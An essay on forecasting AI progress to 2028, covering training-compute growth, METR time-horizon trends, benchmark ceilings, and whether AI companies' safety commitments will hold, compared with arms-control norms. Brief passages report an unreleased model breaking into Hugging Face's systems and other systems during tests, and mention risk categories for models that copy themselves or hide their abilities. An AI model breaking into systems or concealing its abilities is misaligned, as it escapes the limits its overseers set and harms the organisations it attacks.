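If the compute trend began in 2010, it is sixteen years old, and under the Lindy rule it has an 80 per cent chance (16/20) of lasting four more years. If it does, and training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a rate between the two estimates, compute would grow about 410-fold over those four years. If growth instead slowed to 1.5-fold a year after the first two years, compute would grow about 46-fold (4.5² × 1.5²).

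A 20 per cent chance of a break leaves the median at 410-fold but greatly reduces the lower percentiles. If growth drops to 1.5-fold per year whenever the break comes, the tenth percentile is only about 36-fold, because there is a 10 per cent chance of a break within the first 1.8 years. The fifth percentile is 13-fold.

If half of all trend breaks are speed-ups, the 36-fold figure drops to the fifth percentile. But a trend that began in 2020 has only a 60 per cent chance of lasting four more years.

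Here, though, we know much more than the trend's age. One driver is due to run out around 2027, and another can't continue once the leading companies have most of the world's chips. That makes a slowdown by 2030 more likely than not, which brings the median down as well:

| Growth per year | Total after four years | Years until 410-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold throughout | 410-fold | 4 |
| 4.5-fold for one year, then 3.2-fold as runs stop getting longer | 149-fold | 4.9 |
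| 4.5-fold for two years, then 2.5-fold, like recent chip sales | 127-fold | 5.3 |
| 4.5-fold for two years, then 1.5-fold | 46-fold | 9.4 |
| 4.5-fold for two years, then no growth | 20-fold | Never |

A fall in training compute matters much less to the forecast than a slowdown. The record for the largest training run can't fall, though newer models could use less compute. If training compute halved every year after the second, it would be five times its starting level after four years, or 1/81 of the trend level. A slowdown to 1.5-fold annual growth over the same two years would leave it at one-ninth of the trend level. If the slowdown has a 40 per cent chance and the fall a generous 5 per cent, the slowdown reduces the average forecast (on a logarithmic scale) by a factor of 2.4 and the fall by a factor of about 1.25. The difference between a slowdown and a complete stop is also fairly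 small, with total growth over the four years of 46-fold and 20-fold respectively.

Forecasts that model the limits directly also mostly point to a slowdown. SemiAnalysis now expects spending on AI chips to rise from $627 billion in 2027 to $923 billion in 2030, or about 14 per cent a year. If performance per dollar rises by 49 per cent a year, the computing power of new chips would grow about 1.7-fold a year. Two years of 4.5-fold growth and two of 1.7-fold growth would give a 59-fold increase over four years. That is probably somewhat low, because each dollar would buy more computing power as prices fell, and the leading companies could still increase their share. But SemiAnalysis's previous forecast, published only eleven days earlier, implied growth of just 1.9-fold a year over the same period.

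Epoch AI's dashboard says that present trends "appear set to continue through 2030", but Epoch's May newsletter calls the growth of computing power unsustainable "unless the world fundamentally changes soon". The newsletter's case is stronger because it estimates how much continuing the trend would cost. It also forecasts no sudden stop in growth, since even flat spending would keep adding chips for years.

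Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, regard compute trends as one of the more informative inputs to AI forecasts, because these trends follow from hardware economics and from investors risking their own money. They also want independent researchers to stress-test the models built on those trends. A spending forecast for 2030 dropped by 40 per cent in eleven days, which supports the case for such testing.

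Simple damping gives a result similar to that of the supply models. If the logarithm of the growth rate shrinks by a tenth each year, computing power grows about 105-fold in four years, though nobody has shown that a tenth is the right fraction. A reasonable forecast for 2030 would therefore have a median of about 100-fold, a quarter of the 410-fold given by straight extrapolation, and a tenth percentile of around 40-fold. The range should still include 410-fold, because the leading companies could take a larger share of the world's chips and AI revenue may keep growing fast enough to pay for more.

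## Forecasts of what AI systems can do

We can forecast computing power without knowing what AI systems will be able to do with it. The best-known measure of what they can do is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time.

### How METR measures the time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours. Skilled programmers spent more than 2,500 hours on the tasks, and METR defined each task's length as the average time of the successful attempts, except for 21 tasks whose lengths researchers estimated.

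METR then ran each AI model about eight times on every task and fitted a curve to the results:

Chance of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β (beta) sets how sharply the chance of success drops as tasks get longer. The function σ (sigma) turns any number into a probability and zero into one half, so a task exactly as long as the horizon has a 50 per cent chance of success. For example, a model with a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.86 has an 80 per cent chance of success on a 12-minute task and a 20 per cent chance on a five-hour one.

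A model with a two-hour horizon is expected to solve about half of two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies from task to task. According to METR, GPT-5 always solved roughly a third of tasks of about that length, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and by April 2025 OpenAI's o3 had reached 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95 per cent range of 166 to 240). Extending that trend, they expected it to reach one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

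### From seven months to under four

On its revised set of tasks, METR estimated that AI time horizons, the length of tasks that models can complete, have doubled every 89 days since 2024, faster than before. Part of that speed may come from the scale used to measure it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI, so a model needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours. Models moved through the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024.

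But the horizon kept growing quickly afterwards, from about two hours for o3 in April 2025 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a doubling time of just under four months. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. By March that forecast looked much too low, as she admitted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, two forecasters cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5.

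METR published its latest measurements in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, compared with about 3.3-fold under the original trend. At this pace the horizon would reach a working month around July 2027, a year before the earliest date in the 2025 forecast. The new doubling time, about 110 days, is longer than 89 days, but METR has added much longer tasks, so this isn't good evidence of a slowdown.

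Growth rates are better established than the time horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of 12 hours had a 95 per cent range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Choices in the analysis also matter more as fewer of the tasks remain hard for the models. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, with less effect on older ones.

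Training aimed at the test is harder to rule out. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of the original tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that mattered for models in 2025, and that the topics of those tasks were public. A company could have improved its score, even unintentionally, by training on similar problems.

### The dispute over a sigmoid

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a levelling-off fits METR's data at least as well as exponential growth does. They fitted a sigmoid to the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. On their curve, growth slows after 6 June 2025.

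METR had fitted its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 20 per cent miss counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues instead minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. A 20 per cent miss is then an error of 35 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon is 173 minutes, but only about one minute for the first GPT-4, whose horizon is 5.4 minutes. After squaring, the newer model's error counts about a thousand times as much as the first GPT-4's, and GPT-2's counts for almost nothing.

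The curve therefore mostly describes the models of 2025. Their horizons rose from 56 minutes in February to 94 in April, 109 in July, 138 in August and 173 in November. Plotted in minutes, that looks close to a straight line, and the middle of a sigmoid is also nearly straight. But the same figures imply a doubling time of about five and a half months, which is faster than the trend that was supposed to be ending. The newest horizons are also the least certain in minutes, with METR's range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max running from 81 to 411.

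Ge and colleagues report a far smaller average error for their curve than for METR's exponential, but they accept that the comparison isn't fair, because the two curves were fitted to minimise different things. METR also argues against using a sigmoid because, when all the data come from its early part, small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

Their other model has a more interesting argument behind it. It splits a system's ability into the base model, which comes out of pretraining, and reasoning, the later training that teaches a model to work through a problem in steps:

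Horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base model and reasoning each follow their own sigmoid, and the constants γ (gamma) set their importance. Because the two parts multiply, reasoning can grow quickly as the base model levels off, and the total keeps growing at what looks like a steady rate. The fitted turning points were 21 November 2024 for the base model and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. This is Kurzweil's cascade of S-curves without the assumption that another curve will follow. On this view, the time horizon levels off unless researchers find something else as powerful as reasoning, and the paper leaves it to experts in the field to judge how likely that is.

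They write that their goal is "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own" but to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. It would therefore be unfair to score their curves as confident predictions, but later releases can show which of the curves deserved more weight.

A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its turning point. Models released around June 2025 had horizons of about 1.75 hours, so the single sigmoid would level off at roughly 3.5 hours.

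| Model | Estimate published | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the newest in the fit | November 2025 | 2.9 hours | 1.4–6.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.8–21 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026, after correction | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week | |

Opus 4.5's horizon was already above that ceiling before the paper came out, but its range was too wide to be conclusive. Even the low end of Opus 4.6's range was above the ceiling, and GPT-6 Astra's horizon is more than ten times the ceiling.

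The two-part model lasted longer because it closely matched METR's old trend until July 2026. That trend implied about five hours for mid-2026. With reasoning at its halfway point and the base model past its own, the two-part model's ceiling could be at most four times as high, or around 20 hours, which is about half a working week. METR's seven-month exponential was also too low, since extending it from o3 gives only 13 hours for November 2026. So the forecasters who looked for a slowdown and those who assumed no change both missed an upward break in the trend.

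None of this settles whether "capability" is growing exponentially. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree is the same change in temperature. Progress can be charted in hours or log hours, and either choice can make it look faster or slower than it is. A forecaster can avoid the problem by predicting the time horizon itself, but then has to work out what a given horizon would mean in practice.

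### Tests with a maximum score

Most AI tests have a maximum score, so progress on them has to flatten as scores approach 100 per cent. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a typical problem, and its odds of success grow tenfold every two months. Its score rises from 1 per cent to 9, 50, 91 and then 99 per cent. It gains 41 points in each of the two middle periods and only 8 in the last, although its odds kept growing at the same rate. A sigmoid fitted to these scores would have its turning point at 50 per cent, and the date of that turning point would depend on how hard the test was.

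AI scores on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 rose through most of the possible range in eight months. When the test launched in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and leading models scored under 1 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The 30-point gap shows that scores depend partly on the tools around the model. Scores on the adapted setup can't rise any further, even if later models are more capable.

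METR designed the time horizon to have no maximum, but in practice it can't measure far beyond the longest tasks used to calculate it. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned in April that METR's chart "might be obsolete soon". The longer tasks in the November update raised this limit to more than 16 hours but did not remove it.

### Tasks that AI can't do yet

The researcher Ege Erdil argues that extrapolation fails for tasks AI cannot yet do, because a score that has stayed at zero gives forecasters no upward trend to extend. Forecasters can extend a trend in coding because models have been completing increasingly long coding tasks for years, but they have no comparable data for tasks such as choosing a fruitful research direction.

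METR's November update includes tasks of this kind. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. This method is easy to use when a computer can check the answer, but much harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm.

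A score of zero isn't evidence that AI systems will remain unable to do a task. When scores show no trend, a forecast should allow for a wide range of outcomes. A forecaster who looked only at ARC-AGI-3's scores in March 2026 had no trend to extend and would have missed one of the year's fastest rises.

Where AI can do part of the work, its performance in real jobs is well below what the benchmarks suggest. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. Kwa and colleagues (2025) found one reason. On fixes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and AI performance matched what the contractors' times would predict. A one-hour horizon may therefore cover only a few minutes' work for someone who already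 knows the project.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses company data to estimate that benchmark extrapolations give horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI has measured on its internal work and 41 times as long as Google has. Both figures are for tasks that a system completes 80 per cent of the time.

The effect on a forecast depends on whether the gap is stable. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so real work would lag the benchmark by about 18 months at the present pace. If the gap keeps widening, the lag will keep growing too. Naam thinks it is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations did. Kwa and colleagues had found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate, which suggests a stable gap. There is good evidence that the gap is large but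 only weak evidence on whether it is widening, because Naam's comparison covers only four months and the tasks Kwa and colleagues used were still much tidier than most jobs.

### Whether progress is speeding up again

The strongest case for another acceleration comes from a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. They started from METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, perhaps 80 per cent of which METR attributed to AI. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4 per cent.

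The forecasters all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Several simple extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their fuller model that matched the 1.7-fold figure, the median arrival date was February 2027.

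Much of this depends on one estimate that outsiders can't check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR also published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. When a result has less than a 4 per cent chance under somebody's model, either the model or the result may be wrong.

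In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own work, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

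However, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published on 29 November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both accounts could be true if AI is sustaining gains that would otherwise have stopped, as extra research effort has sustained America's steady income growth. AI would then contribute a great deal without raising the growth rate.

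People have expected a jump too early before. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) looks back at arguments that the time horizon could reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was only a little over two hours, although progress had been perhaps 50 per cent faster than its historical rate.

The public record shows one clear acceleration, around 2024, and no clear sign of another. If AI did begin to speed up research at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, released models might not show the effect until 2027.

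### Why seven years is a short record

Between GPT-2 and GPT-6 Astra, the time horizon doubled about 16 times, whereas European homicide halved less than twice in seventy years. AI has already changed so much that seven years of progress are arguably a more thorough test of its trend than a century is of a slow one.

That argument works for limits that depend on how far a quantity has grown. It fails for wars, financial crashes and new laws, because rapid AI progress doesn't make them more frequent. The record for democracy is long enough to include two world wars and a depression. The AI record includes a pandemic, but no collapse in AI investment and no loss of Taiwan's chip factories.

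A short record also makes the growth rate harder to estimate. Under Farmer and Lafond's random walk, the typical error of a ten-year forecast is one and a half times as large when the forecast is based on seven yearly changes as when it is based on a hundred. For a two-year forecast, the error is only about 12 per cent larger. Both figures assume that the growth rate never changes, but the time horizon's rate has already changed once. The record is therefore a reasonable basis for forecasting 2028 but a very poor one for forecasting 2036.

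### A forecast for November 2028

A practical method is to give separate weights to faster, unchanged and slower growth. For example, a forecast might start from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026. The present pace of growth dates from about 2024, so it is almost three years old, and the Lindy rule gives it roughly a 60 per cent chance of lasting two more years. Splitting the other 40 per cent evenly gives 20 per cent each to faster and slower growth. Because growth in computing power will probably slow, it makes sense to move 10 points from unchanged to slower growth.

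Suppose any break comes halfway through the two years. In the slower case, the doubling time returns to its earlier value of seven months. In the faster case, it drops to 2.4 months, making progress one and a half times as fast as now.

| Growth after the first year | Weight | Doublings in two years | Horizon in November 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster (doubling every 2.4 months) | 20% | 8.3 | 12,900 hours, or over 6 working years |
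| Unchanged (3.6 months) | 50% | 6.7 | 4,100 hours, or 2 working years |
| Slower (7 months) | 30% | 5.0 | 1,300 hours, or 8 working months |

The weighted average is 6.5 doublings, which gives a horizon of about 3,700 hours. Averaging the hours directly would give 5,000 because the fastest case would dominate the average. The newest models dominated the fitted sigmoid in much the same way.

The average is only about a tenth below straight extrapolation, and it doesn't depend much on the exact weights. Putting 50 per cent of the weight on slower growth and 10 per cent on faster growth lowers it to 2,600 hours. An error in today's horizon also matters little, because the horizon grows by a factor of 2.3 in just over four months. The main uncertainty is the range of outcomes, which spans a factor of ten even without a complete stall or a much larger acceleration.

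Using those hours to predict when a job will be automated requires another judgement. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon would let a company do without its programmers, or whether any finite horizon would.

In the 2025 data, horizons at 80 per cent reliability were about a fifth as long as those at 50 per cent, so 3,700 hours at 50 per cent converts roughly to 730 hours at 80 per cent. If OpenAI's internal work still lagged the benchmarks by a factor of 33, as Naam estimates for today's models, the horizon for that work would be about 22 hours, or three working days.

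## Forecasts of AI safety norms

Forecasters of AI safety norms have to ask whether limits on a dangerous technology tend to hold after developers or states accept them. They cannot fit a growth rate to norms the way Epoch AI does to training compute. Arms control provides about a century of cases, but AI companies' own written limits are about three years old.

### How norms spread and why some disappear

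Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, describe three stages in the life of a norm. Campaigners first persuade a few governments to adopt it. Once enough have joined, usually about a third of all states, others follow under international pressure, even where few of their own citizens want the change. About 60 governments supported a ban on landmines in May 1997, for example, and more than 120 signed one that December. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted.

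The theory is easy to apply circularly. Adambrown.info's reading notes, *Finnemore and Sikkink*, criticize the two scholars for treating slavery as evidence of a norm and then using the norm to explain slavery.

Panke and Petersohn (2012) argue that some norms disappear because states break them, nobody punishes the violators and other states copy them. Their examples include the norms against mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare. Their 2016 follow-up, *Norm challenges and norm death*, finds that challengers simply stop complying when a norm has no negotiating system around it. *Why norms rarely die* disputes that the norms in Panke and Petersohn's examples are dead. It argues that norms seldom vanish, although compliance rises and falls and states add exceptions.

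Much of this dispute depends on what counts as a norm's strength. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) describes how researchers variously use a norm's legal standing, compliance with it and agreement about it, and often reach competing conclusions. The first two came apart in all four of these weapons cases:

| Limit | On paper | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| No use of nuclear weapons, since 1945 | No general ban that the nuclear powers accept | No use in war for 81 years |
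| No use of chemical weapons, since 1925 | 193 member states | Repeated breaches |
| No anti-personnel landmines, since 1999 | Five members have left | Heavy use by Russia, which never joined |
| Caps on American and Russian nuclear arsenals, since 1972 | Expired in February 2026 | No inspections since 2020 |

### What came before survival or erosion

The norm against using nuclear weapons did not exist at first. NSC 162/2, an American policy paper from October 1953, treated them "as available for use as other munitions". Restraint grew as the Soviet Union became able to retaliate and as confrontations such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened both sides. In January 2022 the five oldest nuclear powers declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Russia, one of the five, invaded Ukraine and put its nuclear forces on alert within two months.

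Fear of retaliation or luck could explain this record without any norm. If the chance of nuclear use were 1 per cent every year, the chance of 81 years without it would still be 44 per cent.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but included no inspections and let states keep their stocks. Italy, a member, used mustard gas in Ethiopia ten years later. Iraq, also a member, gassed Iranian troops in the 1980s and killed thousands of Kurdish civilians at Halabja in 1988. It faced little punishment. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 added inspections and required members to destroy their stocks. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in 2023. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, but international investigators found that its forces used sarin again in 2017.

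Landmines are different because the states that abandoned the ban did so openly. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving the 1997 Ottawa Convention, arguing that the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left that December, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. These five states were about 3 per cent of the convention's members. Norway also borders Russia but stayed, so the threat alone doesn't determine whether a state leaves.

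New START, the 2010 treaty that capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, lost its verification years before it expired. Inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, but said it would respect the caps. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026.

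Weak verification and a rival's conduct preceded most of this erosion, but these cases can't be used to estimate a base rate. They are famous, so they may not be typical, and two of them are not independent, because Russia's war in Ukraine led to both the withdrawals from the landmine treaty and the suspension of New START.

### How the companies' promises changed

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set capability thresholds and required stricter safeguards for models that crossed them. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, all three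 included conditions for halting development and deployment.

Anthropic's first changes to its safety rules were small, and both brought the rules closer to what the company could already do. In October 2024, the company admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities (Anthropic, 2026). It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter security standard, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covered.

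The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had turned towards competitiveness, and one company could not meet the highest security requirements alone. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

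Anthropic also added commitments to produce a Risk Report every three to six months, get outside review of those reports in some circumstances, and keep a public list of safety goals. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in place, but turned some future safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

The person who led the policy's rewrite argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if rivals made no similar ones, but accepts that the company let people believe its commitments were binding. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers consider the commitments broken.

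Deitelhoff et al. (2013) distinguish disputes about how a norm applies from disputes about whether it is right, which they regard as more damaging. Anthropic's change concerned how the norm applies, since the company still recommends the stricter safeguards to everyone. But if each company waits for the others to adopt those safeguards, none of them is bound to do so.

OpenAI loosened its framework earlier. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that in April 2025 the company added categories for models that could copy themselves or hide their abilities, and stopped testing specifically for persuasion, where its recent models had already reached "medium" risk. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk. Fortune (2025) reports that it would now consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical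 risk" one if a rival had already released something similar. The change for high-risk models was partly a relabelling, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, but the clause about rivals did loosen the policy.

Google dropped a pledge from 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025, and its executives cited global competition.

### The tightening of 2026

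The companies became more cautious in the summer of 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published by OpenAI, describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for models OpenAI intended to release, and an indefinite hold on its largest planned training run. OpenAI also began monitoring far more of its training and testing, which increased the computing power needed for the monitored work by roughly 20 per cent. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would revise its framework, most of which dated from 2023.

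On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gave another model, GPT-6 Astra, the company's first "Critical" rating, for its hacking ability, and required stronger safeguards. OpenAI had launched the model by 11 September. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to document a training run's safety before continuing it.

In September, Google raised its security requirements for three types of dangerous capability and began tracking some risks below its existing red lines, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+* (2026). A week later, it withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public, AFP reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

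On 30 November Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer if safety and security had not improved enough by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The delay came nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it applies only to release, whereas the promise also covered training.

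The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. New START specified the first two but still lapsed.

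### Binding rules

Laws in California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers of the most advanced models to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, which the companies first did voluntarily. OpenAI (2026) wrote a separate governance framework in May to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The Commission has yet to show how it will use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reports that it plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December. But some lawyers think a research exemption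 covers the tests in which the companies' models broke into other systems.

Three major bills were before the US Congress or in draft in early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while the FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies, though most of its measures would start only after 18 months. None is law, so the bills are evidence of political demand but not yet of a stronger norm.

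Legislators can also postpone a law. The European Union has moved the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### A discount for 2028

Under the Lindy rule, a three-year-old norm has an even chance of ending within three years and a 60 per cent chance (3/5) of lasting at least two more. The estimate depends heavily on what the forecaster counts as the norm. Anthropic's policy has existed for 3.2 years, which gives it a 62 per cent chance of lasting at least two more. But it has gone through nine versions, and Anthropic (2026) dates the current one from 8 July. That version is five months old, so it has only a 17 per cent chance of lasting another two years. The rule also counts replacement by something stricter as an ending.

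The companies' record shows a similar split:

| Promise | Made | Fate | Years in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: no AI for weapons | June 2018 | Dropped | 6.7 |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | September 2023 | Dropped | 2.4 |
| OpenAI: no release above medium risk | December 2023 | Replaced | 1.3 |
| OpenAI: test for persuasion | December 2023 | Dropped | 1.3 |
| Anthropic: have a public framework | September 2023 | Still in force | 3.2 |
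| OpenAI: have a public framework | December 2023 | Still in force | 3.0 |
| Google DeepMind: have a public framework | May 2024 | Still in force | 2.6 |

Four endings in 20.5 years of promises would imply a 68 per cent chance of lasting two years, close to the Lindy figure. This agreement means little, because the first four promises were listed only because they ended. Comparing the two groups is more useful. The companies kept publishing frameworks but changed specific promises that had become burdensome or awkward. With laws now requiring publication, a forecaster could reasonably put 90 per cent on all three companies still having a public framework in December 2028.

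It is therefore safer to forecast that a company will keep its safety framework than that it will comply with it. Anyone can check whether the document exists, whereas outsiders know about Anthropic's late tests only because the company disclosed them. But the framework's survival is less informative than compliance, because a company could keep the document while weakening what it requires, just as elected leaders have weakened courts without abolishing them.

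Suppose the question is whether a company that finds a serious danger in its best model in December 2028 will hold the model back until it has fixed the problem. Take a 60 per cent chance that a written rule still requires this, an 80 per cent chance that the company obeys such a rule, and a 50 per cent chance that it holds the model back without one. The last two figures are guesses. The total is:

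0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68

A forecaster who had assumed that the norm would hold should lower that probability by about a third, to 68 per cent. If the rule's chance of survival falls from 60 to 40 per cent, the overall probability drops to 62 per cent, and if the chance of compliance instead falls from 80 to 60 per cent, it drops to 56. The forecast is therefore twice as sensitive to compliance, which is also harder to predict.

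Safety may also depend on every leading company behaving well. If three companies each have a 68 per cent chance of holding back and decide independently, the chance that all three do is 31 per cent. But the companies watch one another closely, so their decisions are not independent, and the true chance should be between 31 and 68 per cent.

### Why norms might strengthen

The Lindy rule doesn't account for incidents, which can strengthen a norm as well as break it. Iraq's gas attacks came before the chemical weapons treaty that finally provided for inspections. Lesch (2023), in *From Norm Violations to Norm Development*, uses the ban on torture to argue that violations help a norm develop because international institutions have to respond to them. The AI companies' response in 2026 fits this pattern. Within months of their models breaking into real systems, they had slowed training, restricted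 releases and asked for common rules.

Competition could also start to favour stricter norms, because a company that has already paid for safeguards gains if the law makes its rivals pay too. OpenAI said its own pause had "a real competitive cost", and Amodei proposes principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The cost of pausing may be smaller than companies fear, since Anthropic's shares rose on news that it was delaying its next model, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). But a single share-price rise is weak evidence, and investors might react differently to a year-long pause.

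So far, companies have shown restraint only for short periods and on terms they chose. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon grows by about 30 per cent in six weeks. A company far behind its rivals would find even a six-week delay harder to accept.

An enforceable law would change the forecast most. If it raised both the rule's chance of survival and the chance of compliance to 90 per cent, the chance that one company holds back a dangerous model would rise from 68 to 86 per cent, and the chance that three independent companies all do so would rise from 31 to 64 per cent. Without such a law, January 2027 will be an early test of voluntary restraint. Anthropic must then decide whether to extend its delay, and has set itself a deadline of 15 January for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework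 by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).
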